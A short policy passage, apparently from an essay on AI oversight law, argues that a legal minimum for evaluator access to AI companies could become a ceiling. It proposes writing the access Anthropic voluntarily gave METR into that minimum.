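A legal minimum might also become the most that companies offer. Anthropic voluntarily gave METR desks, staff interviews and transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. Once a statute sets a minimum, a company's lawyers could advise it to provide only what the statute lists. Lawmakers could reduce this risk by including the access METR has already obtained in the minimum, since at least one company has shown it can operate on those terms.
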